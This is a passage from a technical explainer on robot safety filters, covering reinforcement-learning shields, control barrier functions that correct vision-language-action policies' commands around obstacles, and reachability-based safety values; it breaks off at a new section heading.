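Engineers can do most of a shield's slow computation before the robot starts moving. They write a model of the robot and its surroundings, and a rule that the robot must never break. A program then works out, for every situation in the model, which actions still leave a way to keep the rule. While the robot is running, the shield only looks up these actions. Unlike the monitors described so far, a shield comes with a proof that the rule will be kept, but the proof applies to the model and not necessarily to the real robot.

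Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, applied shielding to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and collecting rewards. The program normally learns that an action is harmful by taking it. A shield can prevent this either before the policy chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions, or afterwards, by replacing an unsafe choice with a safe one. The second arrangement also works with a finished policy trained without a shield, because it needs no access to the policy's internals.

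### The model and the rule

The model is usually a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a list of states, a list of actions and, for each state and action, the probability of every possible next state. In reinforcement learning it also has a reward for each step. For a cart on a wet floor, the states could be the squares of a grid, and "go forward" might move the cart one square ahead with probability 0.9 and make it slide sideways with probability 0.1. An MDP's probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so anything from the past that matters, such as how long a valve has been open, must be part of the state.

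Engineers write the rule in temporal logic, which is ordinary logic with a few added terms about time, such as "always", "next", "eventually" and "until". Shields mostly enforce safety rules, which state that something bad never happens. A robot that breaks such a rule does so at a definite moment. "The robot eventually finishes" is not a safety rule, because no matter how long the robot has taken, it might still finish.

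### Working out which actions to allow

Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank. Between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in while the inlet valve is open, and up to 1 litre a second flows out at any time. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must stay put for at least three seconds after it opens or closes. A learning program operates the valve and tries to save energy.

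The calculation works backwards from the violations and assumes the worst possible flow. Suppose the level is in whole litres and 100 counts as an overflow. If the valve has to stay open for one more second, 98 litres is too much, because 2 litres could flow in and none out. With two more seconds to go, 96 litres is too much, and with three, 94. Opening the valve commits the system to three seconds, so the shield forbids it at 94 litres or more. Similarly, the tank could lose 3 litres after the valve closes, so the shield forbids closing it at 3 litres or less.

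For larger problems, a program marks every state that breaks the rule. It then marks every state in which no action is certain to avoid the marked states, and repeats this step until it finds no new states to mark. The shield allows an action only if the action cannot lead to a marked state. For the tank, the program searched 602 states.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the resulting shield enforces the rule whatever the policy does, and that it interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if a violation could otherwise become unavoidable. In effect, the program calculates in advance the last moment at which the shield can step in and still guarantee that the rule is kept.

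A shield that interferes as little as possible also leaves no margin for error. If the real valve took a second longer to close than the model assumes, a tank that started at 93 litres could reach 101. The model therefore has to include delays from sensing, computing and moving, or the shield will intervene too late.

### A limit per step is not a limit per run

On a slippery floor, almost any action has some small chance of ending in an accident, and a shield that tolerates no risk will block nearly everything. The obvious remedy is to allow a little risk at each step, but small risks add up. If a robot takes 20 actions, each with an independent 5% risk of an accident, the chance of at least one accident is

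1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64%.

To keep the risk over the whole run at 5%, each of the 20 actions could carry a risk of only about 0.26%. A robot that receives 20 commands a second for ten minutes takes 12,000 steps, and each could carry a risk of only about 4 in a million.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) show in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that the usual probabilistic shields have this problem. These shields block an action if its risk is too far above that of the safest available action, but they don't keep track of risks already taken.

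In an example adapted from theirs, a robot has to pass three points, and the total risk of an accident may not exceed 20%. At each of the first two points, the robot can take a shortcut with a 10% risk or a detour with none. The third point always carries a 10% risk. With one shortcut, the total risk is 1 − 0.9² = 19%, which is within the limit, but with two it is 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%. The shield should allow the second shortcut only if the robot did not take the first, so it needs a memory of the earlier choice.

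Memory does not solve the problem completely. For any limit between 0% and 100%, Heck and colleagues construct a small model in which no shield can both keep every policy within the limit and leave every safe policy alone. Suppose a robot enters a left or right room with equal probability. In each room it can act safely or take a reckless action that always causes an accident, and the limit is 50%. A policy that is reckless in only one room meets the limit, but one that is reckless in both always has an accident. When the robot is in the left room and the policy chooses the reckless action, nothing in that run shows what the policy would have done in the right room. If the shield blocks the action, it may be interfering with a safe policy. If it allows reckless actions in both rooms, a policy that is reckless in both will exceed the limit.

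Heck and colleagues solve this by deciding in advance which risks to accept. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then go through recorded runs and add the policy's choices one at a time. After each addition, a program recalculates the highest risk that any policy could reach under the shield, and keeps the new choice only if this risk is within the limit. In the two-room example, the program would accept whichever reckless action came first in the records and reject the other.

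Another version needs no records and updates the shield between runs. The shield blocks a new choice the first time and may allow it from the next run on. It must not update during a run, because it could then allow the left-room risk in runs that go left and the right-room risk in runs that go right, and the robot would have an accident every time.

Heck and colleagues tested these shields on four simulated problems. The table shows their results for a policy trained only to maximise reward, with a limit of 20% per run. The last three columns each give the risk of breaking the safety rule, followed by the share of actions the shield allowed.

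| Problem and number of states | Risk without a shield | Zero-risk shield | Per-step shield | Shield built from recorded runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor with a pit, 15 | 12.5% | 0% / 2% | 12.5% / 74% | 12.5% / 97% |
| Power management, 797 | 47.9% | 0% / 77% | 47.9% / 100% | 9.7% / 91% |
| Drone delivery, 1,859 | 24.0% | 0% / 21% | 24.0% / 100% | 20.0% / 66% |
| Larger drone delivery, about 87,000 | 91.2% | 0% / 16% | 13.9% / 92% | 20.0% / 74% |

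The per-step shield exceeded the limit in two of the four problems because it allowed every action. In the larger drone problem, it restricted the policy less than the new shield did and still met the limit, but it had no prior guarantee of doing so. With a strict limit of 5%, the new shield allowed only about 26% of actions in either drone problem. Recorded runs helped little when the policy acted at random, probably because the same sequence of events rarely occurred twice. With such a policy in the smaller drone problem, the new shield allowed 72% of actions, the same as the zero-risk shield.

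Computing the basic risk values in advance took less than a second. Each query while the robot was running took about 0.3 to 1.4 milliseconds on a single processor core, including the simulation. That is negligible compared with the 30 to 50 milliseconds between motor commands.

However, these models are tiny by the standards of robotics. An arm with seven joints and just 100 positions per joint has 100 trillion states, even without counting the joints' speeds or the position of a person nearby. Engineers can shrink a model by leaving out whatever doesn't affect the rule, but for an arm in a kitchen, that may not remove much.

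### When the probabilities are unknown

The main objection to shields is that their guarantee applies only to the model, not to the real world. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, if something happens that the model rules out, the calculation counts the rest of the run as safe, so the guarantee becomes meaningless. Heck and colleagues assume that every probability in the model is known exactly.

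*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each probability in the model with a range. A program tries every action in every state many times and calculates a confidence interval for the probability of each possible outcome. If a cart doesn't slip in 1,000 trials, the 95% interval for its chance of slipping runs from 0 to 0.37%. However, the 95% confidence has to apply to all the intervals at once, so each one has to be wider. With 10,000 intervals, the upper end for the cart rises to about 1.3%.

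The shield treats the limit for the run as a budget. For each action, the policy specifies how much budget will remain in each possible next state, and the shield checks that

worst-case average of the next budgets ≤ present budget.

"Worst-case" means using the least favourable probabilities within the ranges. An accident state has a budget of 100%. Every other state has a minimum budget, calculated in advance, which is an upper bound on the risk of an accident if the robot acts as safely as possible from that state.

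Suppose the current budget is 5% and an action has a 1% to 3% chance of causing an accident. In the worst case, the chance is 3%, so the budget b that remains if there is no accident must satisfy 0.03 × 1 + 0.97 × b ≤ 0.05, which means b can be at most about 2.1%. The shield can allow the action if the next state's minimum budget is no higher than that. If the range were 1% to 6%, the shield would have to block the action, even though the true risk might be only 1%.

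Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield is sound, meaning that every policy that obeys it stays within the limit for all probabilities in the ranges. They also prove that it is optimal. For every policy that is safe in this sense, the shield allows one that earns the same reward, though the reward may be slightly lower if the minimum budgets are approximate. The optimality proof also requires any simplification of the model to keep the details that matter for safety.

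This is consistent with Heck and colleagues' result that no shield can be both safe and fully permissive, because here the policy has to divide up its budget in advance. In the two-room example, it could assign 100% to the left room and 0% to the right, which averages 50%, and the shield would then enforce that plan. An ordinary VLA does not produce such a plan, so in the experiments a simple rule set the budgets by adding the same amount to every state's minimum. This keeps the guarantee but gives the policy somewhat less freedom than the optimality proof shows is possible.

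The tests used two versions each of three simulated problems: media streaming, a grid with bombs, and the video game Pacman. Temporal logic can express complex rules. In the grid, for example, a player who stepped on a bomb had to reach a medic within 10 steps and stay for two steps in a row, with a probability of at least 99%. In standard Pacman, the ghost was allowed to catch the player in at most 5% of runs. Pacman's coins can be in up to 2²⁸ arrangements, but they don't affect safety, and leaving them out reduced the shield's model to 4,624 states.

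Hamel-De le Court and colleagues took between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state. The robust shields met the limit whenever there was enough data to build one, but in a slippery version of Pacman, small samples left the probability ranges too wide for any shield to meet the limit. Shields that used a single best estimate of each probability earned high rewards but often broke the limit when samples were small. As the samples grew, the robust shields' rewards approached those of a shield with perfect knowledge. Each evaluation had only 15 runs, too few to confirm a 5% limit by experiment, so the safety claim depends on the proof.

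Collecting this much data on a physical robot would be hard. At one trial a second, trying one action 1,000 times in each of 4,624 states would take more than seven weeks. Some trials would also cause the accidents the shield is meant to prevent. Developers would probably use a simulator instead, but then the 95% confidence would apply to the simulator.

### Checking for a way back

Robots move continuously rather than from square to square, so control barrier functions correct continuous commands directly. Another approach is to check before each action that the robot could still get back to safety. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses this approach for robots whose equations of motion are unknown.

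Before the robot starts, engineers supply a simple backup controller and a "home" region of states where that controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely. The robot's movements then provide data for a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an average outcome and a spread around it, which is wider where there is less data.

The shield uses the Simplex architecture with a switch that looks ahead. At each step, it predicts what will happen if the robot takes the policy's proposed action and then follows the backup controller for a fixed number of steps. Each prediction is a region that should contain the robot's true state with a probability of 99.99%. If every region avoids the unsafe states and the last one lies inside the home region, the robot takes the proposed action. Otherwise the backup controller takes over, and an earlier check has already shown that it can bring the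 robot home.

Goodall and Belardinelli add up the risks allowed at each step to get an upper limit on the risk for the whole run. If each step is allowed a risk of 0.01%, the limit is 2% for a run of 200 steps and 10% for a run of 1,000. The limit holds even if the risks are not independent. The caption of their results table gives a per-step risk of 0.001%, but most of the limits in the table match 0.01%.

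In ten simulated tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and steering around obstacles, the shield prevented all violations by the end of training. Some violations occurred early in training, when the Gaussian process had little data. The guarantee assumes that the predicted states follow a bell curve, but in one obstacle task, Goodall and Belardinelli's statistical tests rejected this assumption at 13 of 21 time steps. The departures were small, but even small departures can matter for a risk of 1 in 10,000, because it depends on the extreme ends of the curve.

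With a poor backup controller, a shield can keep a robot safe but stop it from doing its task. In one simulation, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward without falling. Its home region was so small that the backup controller overrode the learned policy at every step. The robot stayed upright for all 1,000 steps but failed the task completely.

The checks are also slow. For the cart and pole, whose state is only four numbers, checking a single action took 0.7 seconds when looking 5 steps ahead, 1.7 seconds for 20 steps and 6.5 seconds for 100. Simulating 5,000 possible futures instead took 36 seconds for 20 steps. These delays may be tolerable for training in simulation, but they are too long for a robot that needs a new command every 50 milliseconds.

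### What the model leaves out

Ranges and confidence bounds help when the numbers in a model are uncertain, but not when the model omits something important. If no state in the model includes a person's hand, the shield won't stop the robot from hitting one. Someone also has to think of each rule in advance.

A shield also needs the robot's current state as input. A simulator provides it immediately. Goodall and Belardinelli add sensor noise but assume that its size is known. A robot working near people has to locate them in camera images, and even a shield that runs in a millisecond has to wait for the result. In Bricher and Müller's tests, locating people took up to several hundred milliseconds.

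The three shielding methods from 2026 were tested only in simulation. RoboGuard's temporal-logic checks have run on a physical wheeled robot, but they screen whole plans, not individual movements. For robot arms, *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research up to April 2026, lists weak formal support for long tasks with a lot of physical contact as a persistent gap in the field. Such contact is hard to model because small differences in friction or grip can determine whether an object slips.

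## How do control barrier functions correct a policy's actions in real time?

A robot arm has far too many possible positions and speeds to list in the kind of table a shield looks up, so a control barrier function (CBF) uses a formula instead. Its value is non-negative in states where the robot is safe, and it limits how fast the robot may approach the edge of the safe region. A safety filter evaluates the formula at every step, often 20 or more times a second, and changes the policy's command only if the command would break the limit.

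### The condition and the correction

Engineers first choose a function h of the state x, which includes the positions of the robot and the obstacles. The safe set contains every state where h(x) ≥ 0. For collision avoidance, h is usually the gap between the robot and an obstacle, minus any safety margin.

A filter that only required h ≥ 0 would let the robot run at full speed until the gap reached zero. The filter therefore limits how fast h may fall:

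dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

Here α is a function that is zero when h is zero and grows with h, so the robot may approach the boundary quickly from far away but may not cross it. The simplest choice is a constant times h. With a constant of 10 per second, a gap of 5 centimetres may shrink by at most 0.5 metres per second, and a gap of 1 centimetre by at most 0.1 metres per second.

If h falls as fast as this rule permits, then h(t) = h(0) × e^(−10t). The gap shrinks by 63% every tenth of a second but never reaches zero, so a robot that starts in the safe set stays there.

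The gap depends on how the obstacle moves as well as on how the robot moves. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, write the two parts separately:

dh/dt = ∇h · (f(x) + g(x)u) + ∂h/∂t.

Here u is the command, f(x) describes how the robot would move without a command, and g(x) describes the command's effect. The gradient ∇h points in the direction in which h grows fastest. The last term is the change caused by the obstacle's movement, and filters designed for static scenes leave it out.

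This expression is linear in u, so the condition rules out every command on one side of a flat plane. The filter then finds the nearest permitted command:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

Finding the corrected command is a quadratic program, a kind of problem that standard software can solve in milliseconds or less. Suppose the gripper is 2 centimetres from an obstacle, so it may approach at no more than 0.2 metres a second. If the policy's command is 0.3 metres a second towards the obstacle and 0.4 sideways, the filter cuts the approach speed to 0.2 and leaves the sideways speed alone, so the gripper starts to slide past. Each further obstacle adds another condition, and sometimes no command satisfies them all.

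The proof assumes that the filter updates the command continuously, but a real filter holds each command until the next step. With a constant of 10 per second, a robot that holds the maximum permitted approach speed for a tenth of a second closes the whole gap. If the filter runs at 20 steps a second, the robot closes at most half the gap in each step. A filter that checked only the first action of a 0.4-second chunk could therefore allow a collision, which is why most filters check each action just before the robot executes it.

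### What old data does to the limit

Suppose a gripper and an object are moving towards each other along a line. The object moves at 0.3 metres a second, the measured gap is 0.05 metres, and the filter's constant is 10 per second. If the gripper advances at v metres a second, the gap shrinks at v + 0.3. The filter requires v + 0.3 ≤ 10 × 0.05, so the gripper can advance at no more than 0.2 metres a second.

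This is correct only if the measurement is current. If it is τ seconds old, the object has moved 0.3τ metres closer in the meantime. The robot can allow for its own movement, which its joint sensors measure almost at once. The true limit is then

v ≤ 10 × (0.05 − 0.3τ) − 0.3.

| Age of the measurement | True gap | What the robot may do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 5.0 cm | Advance at up to 0.20 m/s |
| 0.05 s | 3.5 cm | Advance at up to 0.05 m/s |
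| 0.10 s | 2.0 cm | Must retreat at 0.10 m/s or more |
| 0.15 s | 0.5 cm | Must retreat at 0.25 m/s or more |

A filter that ignored the age of its data would let the robot advance at 0.2 metres per second in every row. In the last row, the gap would close in a hundredth of a second, even though the filter had satisfied its condition exactly.

Engineers can subtract the distance the object might have covered during the delay, though this keeps the robot farther away. They can also choose a smaller constant, as AlphaAdj does when its vision-language model indicates that more caution is needed. In this example, each extra hundredth of a second of delay lowers the permitted speed by 0.03 metres a second with a constant of 10, but by only 0.006 with a constant of 2. With the smaller constant, however, the robot would have had to start retreating much earlier.

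The filter also needs the object's speed. Software usually estimates this from successive positions, which adds another delay when the object speeds up or turns. In *Radar-Native Control Barrier Functions*, Mootz, Mojtahedi and Akhavian (2026) measure speed directly from the Doppler shift of a reflected radar signal. In 508 encounters that the robot could physically escape by retreating, an obstacle entered the safety buffer twice with the radar measurement, compared with 15 and 25 times with two standard estimators. The safety guarantee covers only distance along the robot's forward direction and assumes that the radar never loses the obstacle.

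An obstacle does not constrain the robot's actions until the sensors detect it. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) therefore adds a condition that links detection range, update period and the speeds of the robot and obstacle. This condition ensures that the robot is still in a safe state when a new obstacle first appears in the data.

### AEGIS

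In *VLSA* (December 2025), Hu, Liu and colleagues applied a control barrier function filter to vision-language-action models. Their system, AEGIS, filters the commands of an already trained policy, so the policy needs no retraining.

At the start of a task, AEGIS uses a vision-language model to identify the one object most likely to be in the way, based on the instruction and an image. An object detector locates that object in the image, and depth cameras supply points on its surface. AEGIS removes outliers and fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the remaining points. A second ellipsoid encloses the gripper. The function h measures the separation between the two ellipsoids, using a plane that touches the gripper's ellipsoid and has the obstacle on its far side. AEGIS sets α(h) = 10h, as in the example above.

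Hu and colleagues also built a benchmark, SafeLIBERO, by adding obstacles to 16 simulated tabletop tasks. They put an obstacle either near the object to be picked up or in the arm's path, and ran 50 episodes of each version, 1,600 in all. They tested the policy π0.5 in two settings, one where the gripper could move but not rotate and one where it could do both.

| Setting | Collisions avoided, without / with AEGIS | Tasks completed, without / with AEGIS |
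|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 18.7% / 77.9% | 50.9% / 68.1% |
| All motions | 17.1% / 68.9% | 57.8% / 67.5% |

Task success rose because the unfiltered policy often knocked over obstacles, which then hid the target object. All the collisions are with household objects. The benchmark records a collision when an obstacle moves more than a millimetre, so the scores measure whether objects were disturbed and give no direct evidence about injury.

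The AEGIS filter takes 0.356 milliseconds per step on an RTX 4090 graphics card. This covers only the optimisation, because AEGIS locates the obstacle once and reuses the result. Perception is far slower. Agarwal (2026) ran a similar pipeline on a laptop in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, and naming the hazard took 1.15 seconds and detecting it another 0.46 seconds.

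Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will not hit the obstacle if several assumptions hold. The vision-language model must name the right object, and cleaning the depth data must not remove part of it. The two ellipsoids must start apart and completely enclose the obstacle and the gripper. The gripper must move as commanded, and the obstacle must stay where it was. Some of these conditions are hard to ensure. For example, AEGIS removes outliers by discarding the 20% of points farthest from the centre, which on a tall bottle could include the neck.

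### Why collisions remain

Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions mainly to perception errors, such as naming the wrong obstacle or underestimating its size, but give no count. They also mention that parts of the arm that AEGIS does not protect occasionally hit something. Later experiments suggest that these unprotected parts matter more than this implies.

In *WBAG*, Zhen, Jo and colleagues (2026) reran AEGIS with the obstacle specified in advance, so it could not misidentify it. AEGIS still kept the scene undisturbed in only 70.9% of episodes. A better image-segmentation model raised this to 72.9%. Guarding against every object in the scene instead of one raised it to 82.8%, and protecting the whole arm and whatever it was holding raised it to 97.4%.

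Agarwal measured the effect of perception more directly by comparing camera estimates of a hazard's shape and position with exact values from the simulator. With only the gripper protected, the arm disturbed a stationary hazard in 31.3% of episodes with cameras and 21.9% with exact values, a reduction of less than a third. Protecting the wrist and forearm as well lowered these rates to 25.2% and 14.4%.

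Three research groups have compared AEGIS with filters that protect more of the arm. Each table cell gives the share of SafeLIBERO episodes without a collision, followed by the share in which the robot also completed its task.

| Study | No filter | AEGIS | Wider filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhen and colleagues | 21.3% / 19.0% | 70.9% / 51.1% | 97.4% / 59.4% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | 23.1% / 18.3% | 73.0% / 54.4% | 91.2% / 52.1% |
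| Agarwal | 16.6% / 15.1% | 69.3% / 49.8% | 73.0% / 51.7% |

The studies count collisions differently, so the rows are not strictly comparable. For instance, Zhen and colleagues count a collision when any uninvolved object moves more than a centimetre, while Agarwal counts one when a single chosen hazard moves a millimetre.

Much of the gap between Agarwal's result and the other two probably exists because Agarwal's filter does not model the object in the gripper, while the other two do. A carton of milk that the robot is carrying, for example, can hit a glass that the arm itself would miss. When Zhen and colleagues left the held object out, their rate fell from 97.4% to 77.5%. Wilkinson and colleagues' rate fell from 91.2% to 76.7% when they did the same. When Zhen and colleagues protected the held object and the gripper but not the rest of the arm, their rate was 68.4%.

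Zhen and colleagues say that their guarantee also does not cover the moment when the robot grasps an object. The held object then becomes part of what the filter protects. If it is already too close to something else, the robot is outside the safe set without having moved.

Wider protection takes longer to compute. Zhen and colleagues' filter takes an average of 26.8 milliseconds per step, about 75 times as long as AEGIS's optimisation, with most of that time spent searching for the closest points between shapes. This still fits within a 50-millisecond step, but Zhen and colleagues tested the filter only in simulation with stationary obstacles.

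### Obstacles that move

*Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) addresses the problem that AEGIS locates its obstacle only once. Its system, KNOWS, avoids the slow vision-language model by reading information from inside the policy. VLAs contain many attention heads, components that weigh how relevant each part of the input is to the next action. Park and colleagues found one head in π0.5 that reliably concentrates on the object the robot is about to handle. KNOWS treats that object as the target and everything else as an obstacle. If no object stands out clearly, it treats them all as obstacles. A fast segmentation model updates the objects' positions at every step.

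Park and colleagues added moving obstacles to SafeLIBERO. Each one travels between two points in 1.5 seconds, on a path chosen to interfere with the arm, and then stops. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, the robot collided in 76% of episodes without a filter, 71% with a filter that located the obstacle only once, and 27% with KNOWS. Locating the obstacle only once therefore helped little, even though that filter got the obstacle's initial position from the simulator.

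When the obstacles stood still, KNOWS also had collisions in about 27% of episodes, compared with 21% for the filter that located them only once. At this speed, updating the positions therefore seems to remove most of the extra danger from obstacle movement. It does not prevent collisions with other causes, such as an unprotected elbow.

It is less clear whether KNOWS can run this fast on a robot. It takes an average of 49.3 milliseconds per step, including 19.3 for segmentation and 11.4 for the optimisation, and a new command is due every 50. The policy needs another 243 milliseconds for each chunk of eight actions, or about 30 per action. Park and colleagues conclude that the system keeps up, which is possible only if the filter and the policy run in parallel. They used separate graphics cards, which would allow this, but they do not say whether the two computations overlapped. If the filter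 and the policy ran one after the other, each action would take about 80 milliseconds, limiting the system to 12 or 13 commands a second.

Even in parallel, an average of 49.3 milliseconds leaves almost no time for a slow step. The collision rates probably do not reflect such delays, because a simulator like this one normally waits for the next command before moving anything. On a physical robot, the positions would be about 0.05 seconds old once the filter had processed them, and up to 0.1 seconds old including the wait for the next image. In the one-dimensional example, the robot can still advance slowly when its position data is 0.05 seconds old, but it has to retreat when the data is 0.1 seconds old.

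KNOWS also lacks a strict guarantee. Its formula for h simplifies one that would prove that two ellipsoids are separate, and Park and colleagues describe it as a practical safety margin. If no permitted command exists, KNOWS stops the arm, whereas Agarwal's filter executes the policy's original command.

Agarwal uses less computation to follow a moving hazard. The filter fits an ellipsoid once, then shifts its centre by tracking small patches of the image, which takes 3.1 milliseconds per update. In one test, the hazard moved 30 centimetres from its starting point at 5 centimetres a second. The arm disturbed the hazard in 30.3% of episodes when the filter kept using the starting position and in 22.4% when it tracked the movement.

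In this test, updating the hazard's position once a second worked about as well as updating it 20 times a second, and the collision rate rose clearly only when updates were two or more seconds apart. But the hazard moved only 5 centimetres in a second, a distance that a walking person covers in about 0.03 seconds.

In another experiment, Agarwal moved a stationary hazard after the filter had located it, without updating the filter. When the hazard was moved 2.5 centimetres, the filter kept 82% of its benefit, measured as the reduction in collisions. At 5 centimetres, it kept only 28%. A hand moving at 0.3 metres a second covers 5 centimetres in about 0.17 seconds, so if its movement had the same effect, the filter would lose most of its benefit in that time.

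Under blocking execution, the filter also stalls while the policy computes a chunk of actions, which takes 177 milliseconds in Agarwal's system. During that time, the arm can't move away from an approaching hazard. In tests on a physical arm, a person carried the hazard across the arm's path by hand. The arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

On their physical robot, Wilkinson and colleagues run the policy 10 times a second, update a three-dimensional map of occupied space 40 times a second, and run the filter 150 times a second. They compute h from the map by solving Poisson's equation, which gives a smooth function that is zero on every obstacle's surface and positive in free space. A person and a ball repeatedly entered the workspace while the arm twice moved a banana to a bowl, and h stayed positive for every part of the arm.

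This is a promising demonstration on real hardware, but h came from the same map that the filter used, so it would not reveal a collision with something the map showed too late. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the map lags behind fast obstacles. Their laser scanner delivers 20 scans a second. If only this scanner detects an obstacle, waiting for the next scan, map and filter step could take up to about 0.08 seconds, not counting computation time.

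### Building the constraint into the policy's plan

A filter that checks one action at a time lets the robot head straight for an obstacle and intervenes only at close range, where the correction has to be large. The robot may also get stuck, with the policy repeatedly commanding it forward and the filter repeatedly stopping it.

In July 2026, English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, moved the correction into the process that generates the action chunk. After each of the 10 steps in which π0.5 refines a chunk, the method adds up the planned movements to predict where the gripper would be after each of the chunk's 10 actions. It then computes the clearance B_j at each predicted position j and requires

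B_j ≥ (1 − γ) × B_(j−1).

This is the discrete-time version of the barrier condition. English and colleagues set γ to 0.9, so the clearance may shrink by at most 90% from one position to the next. If the plan breaks the condition anywhere, an optimiser finds the smallest change to the whole chunk that makes it meet the condition, and the policy continues refining from the corrected plan. A collision predicted for the eighth action can therefore change the first, and later refinement steps can adjust the rest of the movement to suit the detour.

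On SafeLIBERO, the robot avoided collisions in 82.8% of episodes and completed 81.6% of tasks, compared with 77.9% and 68.1% for AEGIS. The gain was largest on long tasks, where success rose from 43.8% to 76.8%.

The comparison favours the new method in two ways. It took the obstacles' positions from the simulator, while AEGIS had to find them with cameras. Its episodes also seem to have had a longer time limit, since they averaged more than 300 steps on several of the shorter tasks, while Hu and colleagues stopped AEGIS at 300. Some of the extra successes may have needed that extra time. The method still protects only the gripper. Collisions occurred in 17% of episodes even with exact obstacle positions, which is further evidence that perception errors are not the only cause.

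The method checks each chunk of 10 actions against the obstacle positions known when the policy generates it, so it can miss a collision with an obstacle that moves while the robot executes the chunk. At 20 actions a second, execution takes half a second, during which a hand moving at 0.3 metres a second travels 15 centimetres. To account for this movement, the robot would need a second filter that checks each action against fresh data.

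*SafeFlowMatcher* (2025) also combined barrier conditions with generated plans, for tasks such as mazes and simulated walking, but it used models built for planning instead of a general VLA. The barrier-based filter in *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) corrects all the actions in a chunk together after the policy has generated them, because correcting them one by one suits VLAs poorly. In a physical test, it steered an arm around a fragile bottle.

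### When corrections confuse the policy

A correction can prevent a collision but still make the task fail. The policy's training demonstrations were recorded without a filter, so they contain no such corrections. Hu and colleagues saw AEGIS lift the arm over an obstacle to heights that were rare in the training data, after which the policy sometimes behaved erratically and never got back to its goal. In Agarwal's tests with stationary hazards, the robot avoided the hazard but failed its task in 1.5% of episodes without a filter and 21.9% with a filter protecting the arm.

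Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, found a more extreme case when they added a moving ball to three simulated tasks. Their policy completed the tasks 91% of the time without a filter, but only 4% with a control barrier function. AEGIS raised task success on SafeLIBERO, where collisions often spoiled the task. In these three tasks, avoiding collisions could improve success much less, and leaving the familiar path could reduce it a lot.

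Their alternative, PACS, turns each action chunk into a smooth trajectory and changes only the arm's speed along it, so the arm never leaves the path. Up to 1,000 times a second, PACS calculates everywhere the ball could be, given the ball's maximum speed, the measurement error and the sensor's delay. The arm may continue only if it could still stop in time on its own path. Otherwise it carries out the last braking maneuver that passed this check. Task success was 69% when any contact with a moving arm was forbidden, and 72% when gentle contact was allowed.

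PACS explicitly accounts for old data, which most of the barrier filters above do not. But braking doesn't help if an obstacle stays in the path, and a stopped arm can't move away from a person who keeps approaching.

In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) keep the barrier function and change the training data instead. The total number of demonstrations stays the same, but the demonstrators vary the route to the goal, curving or swerving left or right even when nothing is in the way. This gives the policy some experience of the places a filter might push it to. Developers who know what obstacles to expect can also record detours around real ones.

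Huang and colleagues tested this on a physical Franka arm with obstacles blocking its usual path. In the best case, 90% of runs succeeded without a collision, compared with 0% for ordinary policies. However, developers have to collect new demonstrations and retrain the policy, so they can no longer just add the filter to a finished robot.

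## Can a safety filter handle hazards that are hard to write as equations?

If a robot arm picks up an open bag of sweets by its closed end and lifts too sharply, the sweets spill onto the table. A spill is easy to see in a photograph, but a control barrier function would need a formula for how close the bag is to spilling. Nobody knows how to write that formula, because it would have to describe soft plastic and dozens of loose sweets, most of them out of the cameras' view.

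Just before the sweets spill, they are already sliding and no movement of the arm can keep them in, even though nothing has fallen yet. A latent safety filter is meant to act earlier, while the spill can still be prevented. It learns from recorded data what a failure looks like and when it becomes unavoidable.

### A value for every state

The underlying method is Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, from control theory. Like the shield for the hot-water tank, it works backwards from failure, but it gives each state a number. It starts with a margin function ℓ(s), which is negative in failure states and positive elsewhere. The value V(s) is the lowest margin the robot will reach, starting from state s, if it always acts as safely as possible. If V(s) is negative, the robot can no longer avoid failure.

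The values satisfy the safety Bellman equation:

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }.

Here f(s, a) is the state that follows when the robot takes action a in state s. The value is the lower of the present margin and the value of the best state the robot can reach next. The table shows this calculation for the bag, using invented margins.

| State | Margin | Possible next states | Value |
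|---|---|---|---|
| Resting on the table | 3 | Resting (wait) or tilted (lift gently) | min(3, max(3, 2)) = 3 |
| Tilted | 2 | Resting (lower the bag) or sliding (yank it up) | min(2, max(3, −1)) = 2 |
| Sweets sliding | 1 | Spilled, whatever the robot does | min(1, −1) = −1 |
| Spilled | −1 | Spilled | −1 |

A detector that looks for spilled sweets would find nothing wrong while the sweets are still sliding, but the value is already −1. The calculation also produces a safety policy, which always picks the action that leads to the highest value. In the tilted state, it lowers the bag. Once the filter allows the yank, it can no longer prevent the spill.

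The equation can have more than one solution. Waiting leads from the resting state back to itself, so a value of 0 for both the resting and the tilted state would satisfy the equation too, and a learning program could settle on it. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the usual remedy to work by Fisac and colleagues in 2019, who added a discount factor γ slightly below 1:

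V(s) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }.

This version has a single solution, but it overestimates safety when a failure is far off. Suppose a series of states with margin 1 leads inevitably to a spill with margin −1. The discounted value n steps before the spill is 1 − 2γⁿ. With γ at 0.9, the value is positive seven or more steps before the spill, so a robot that is certain to fail would still appear safe. With γ at 0.99, this error occurs only 69 or more steps before the spill, which is at least 4.6 seconds at 15 steps a second.

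### Computing the value inside a world model

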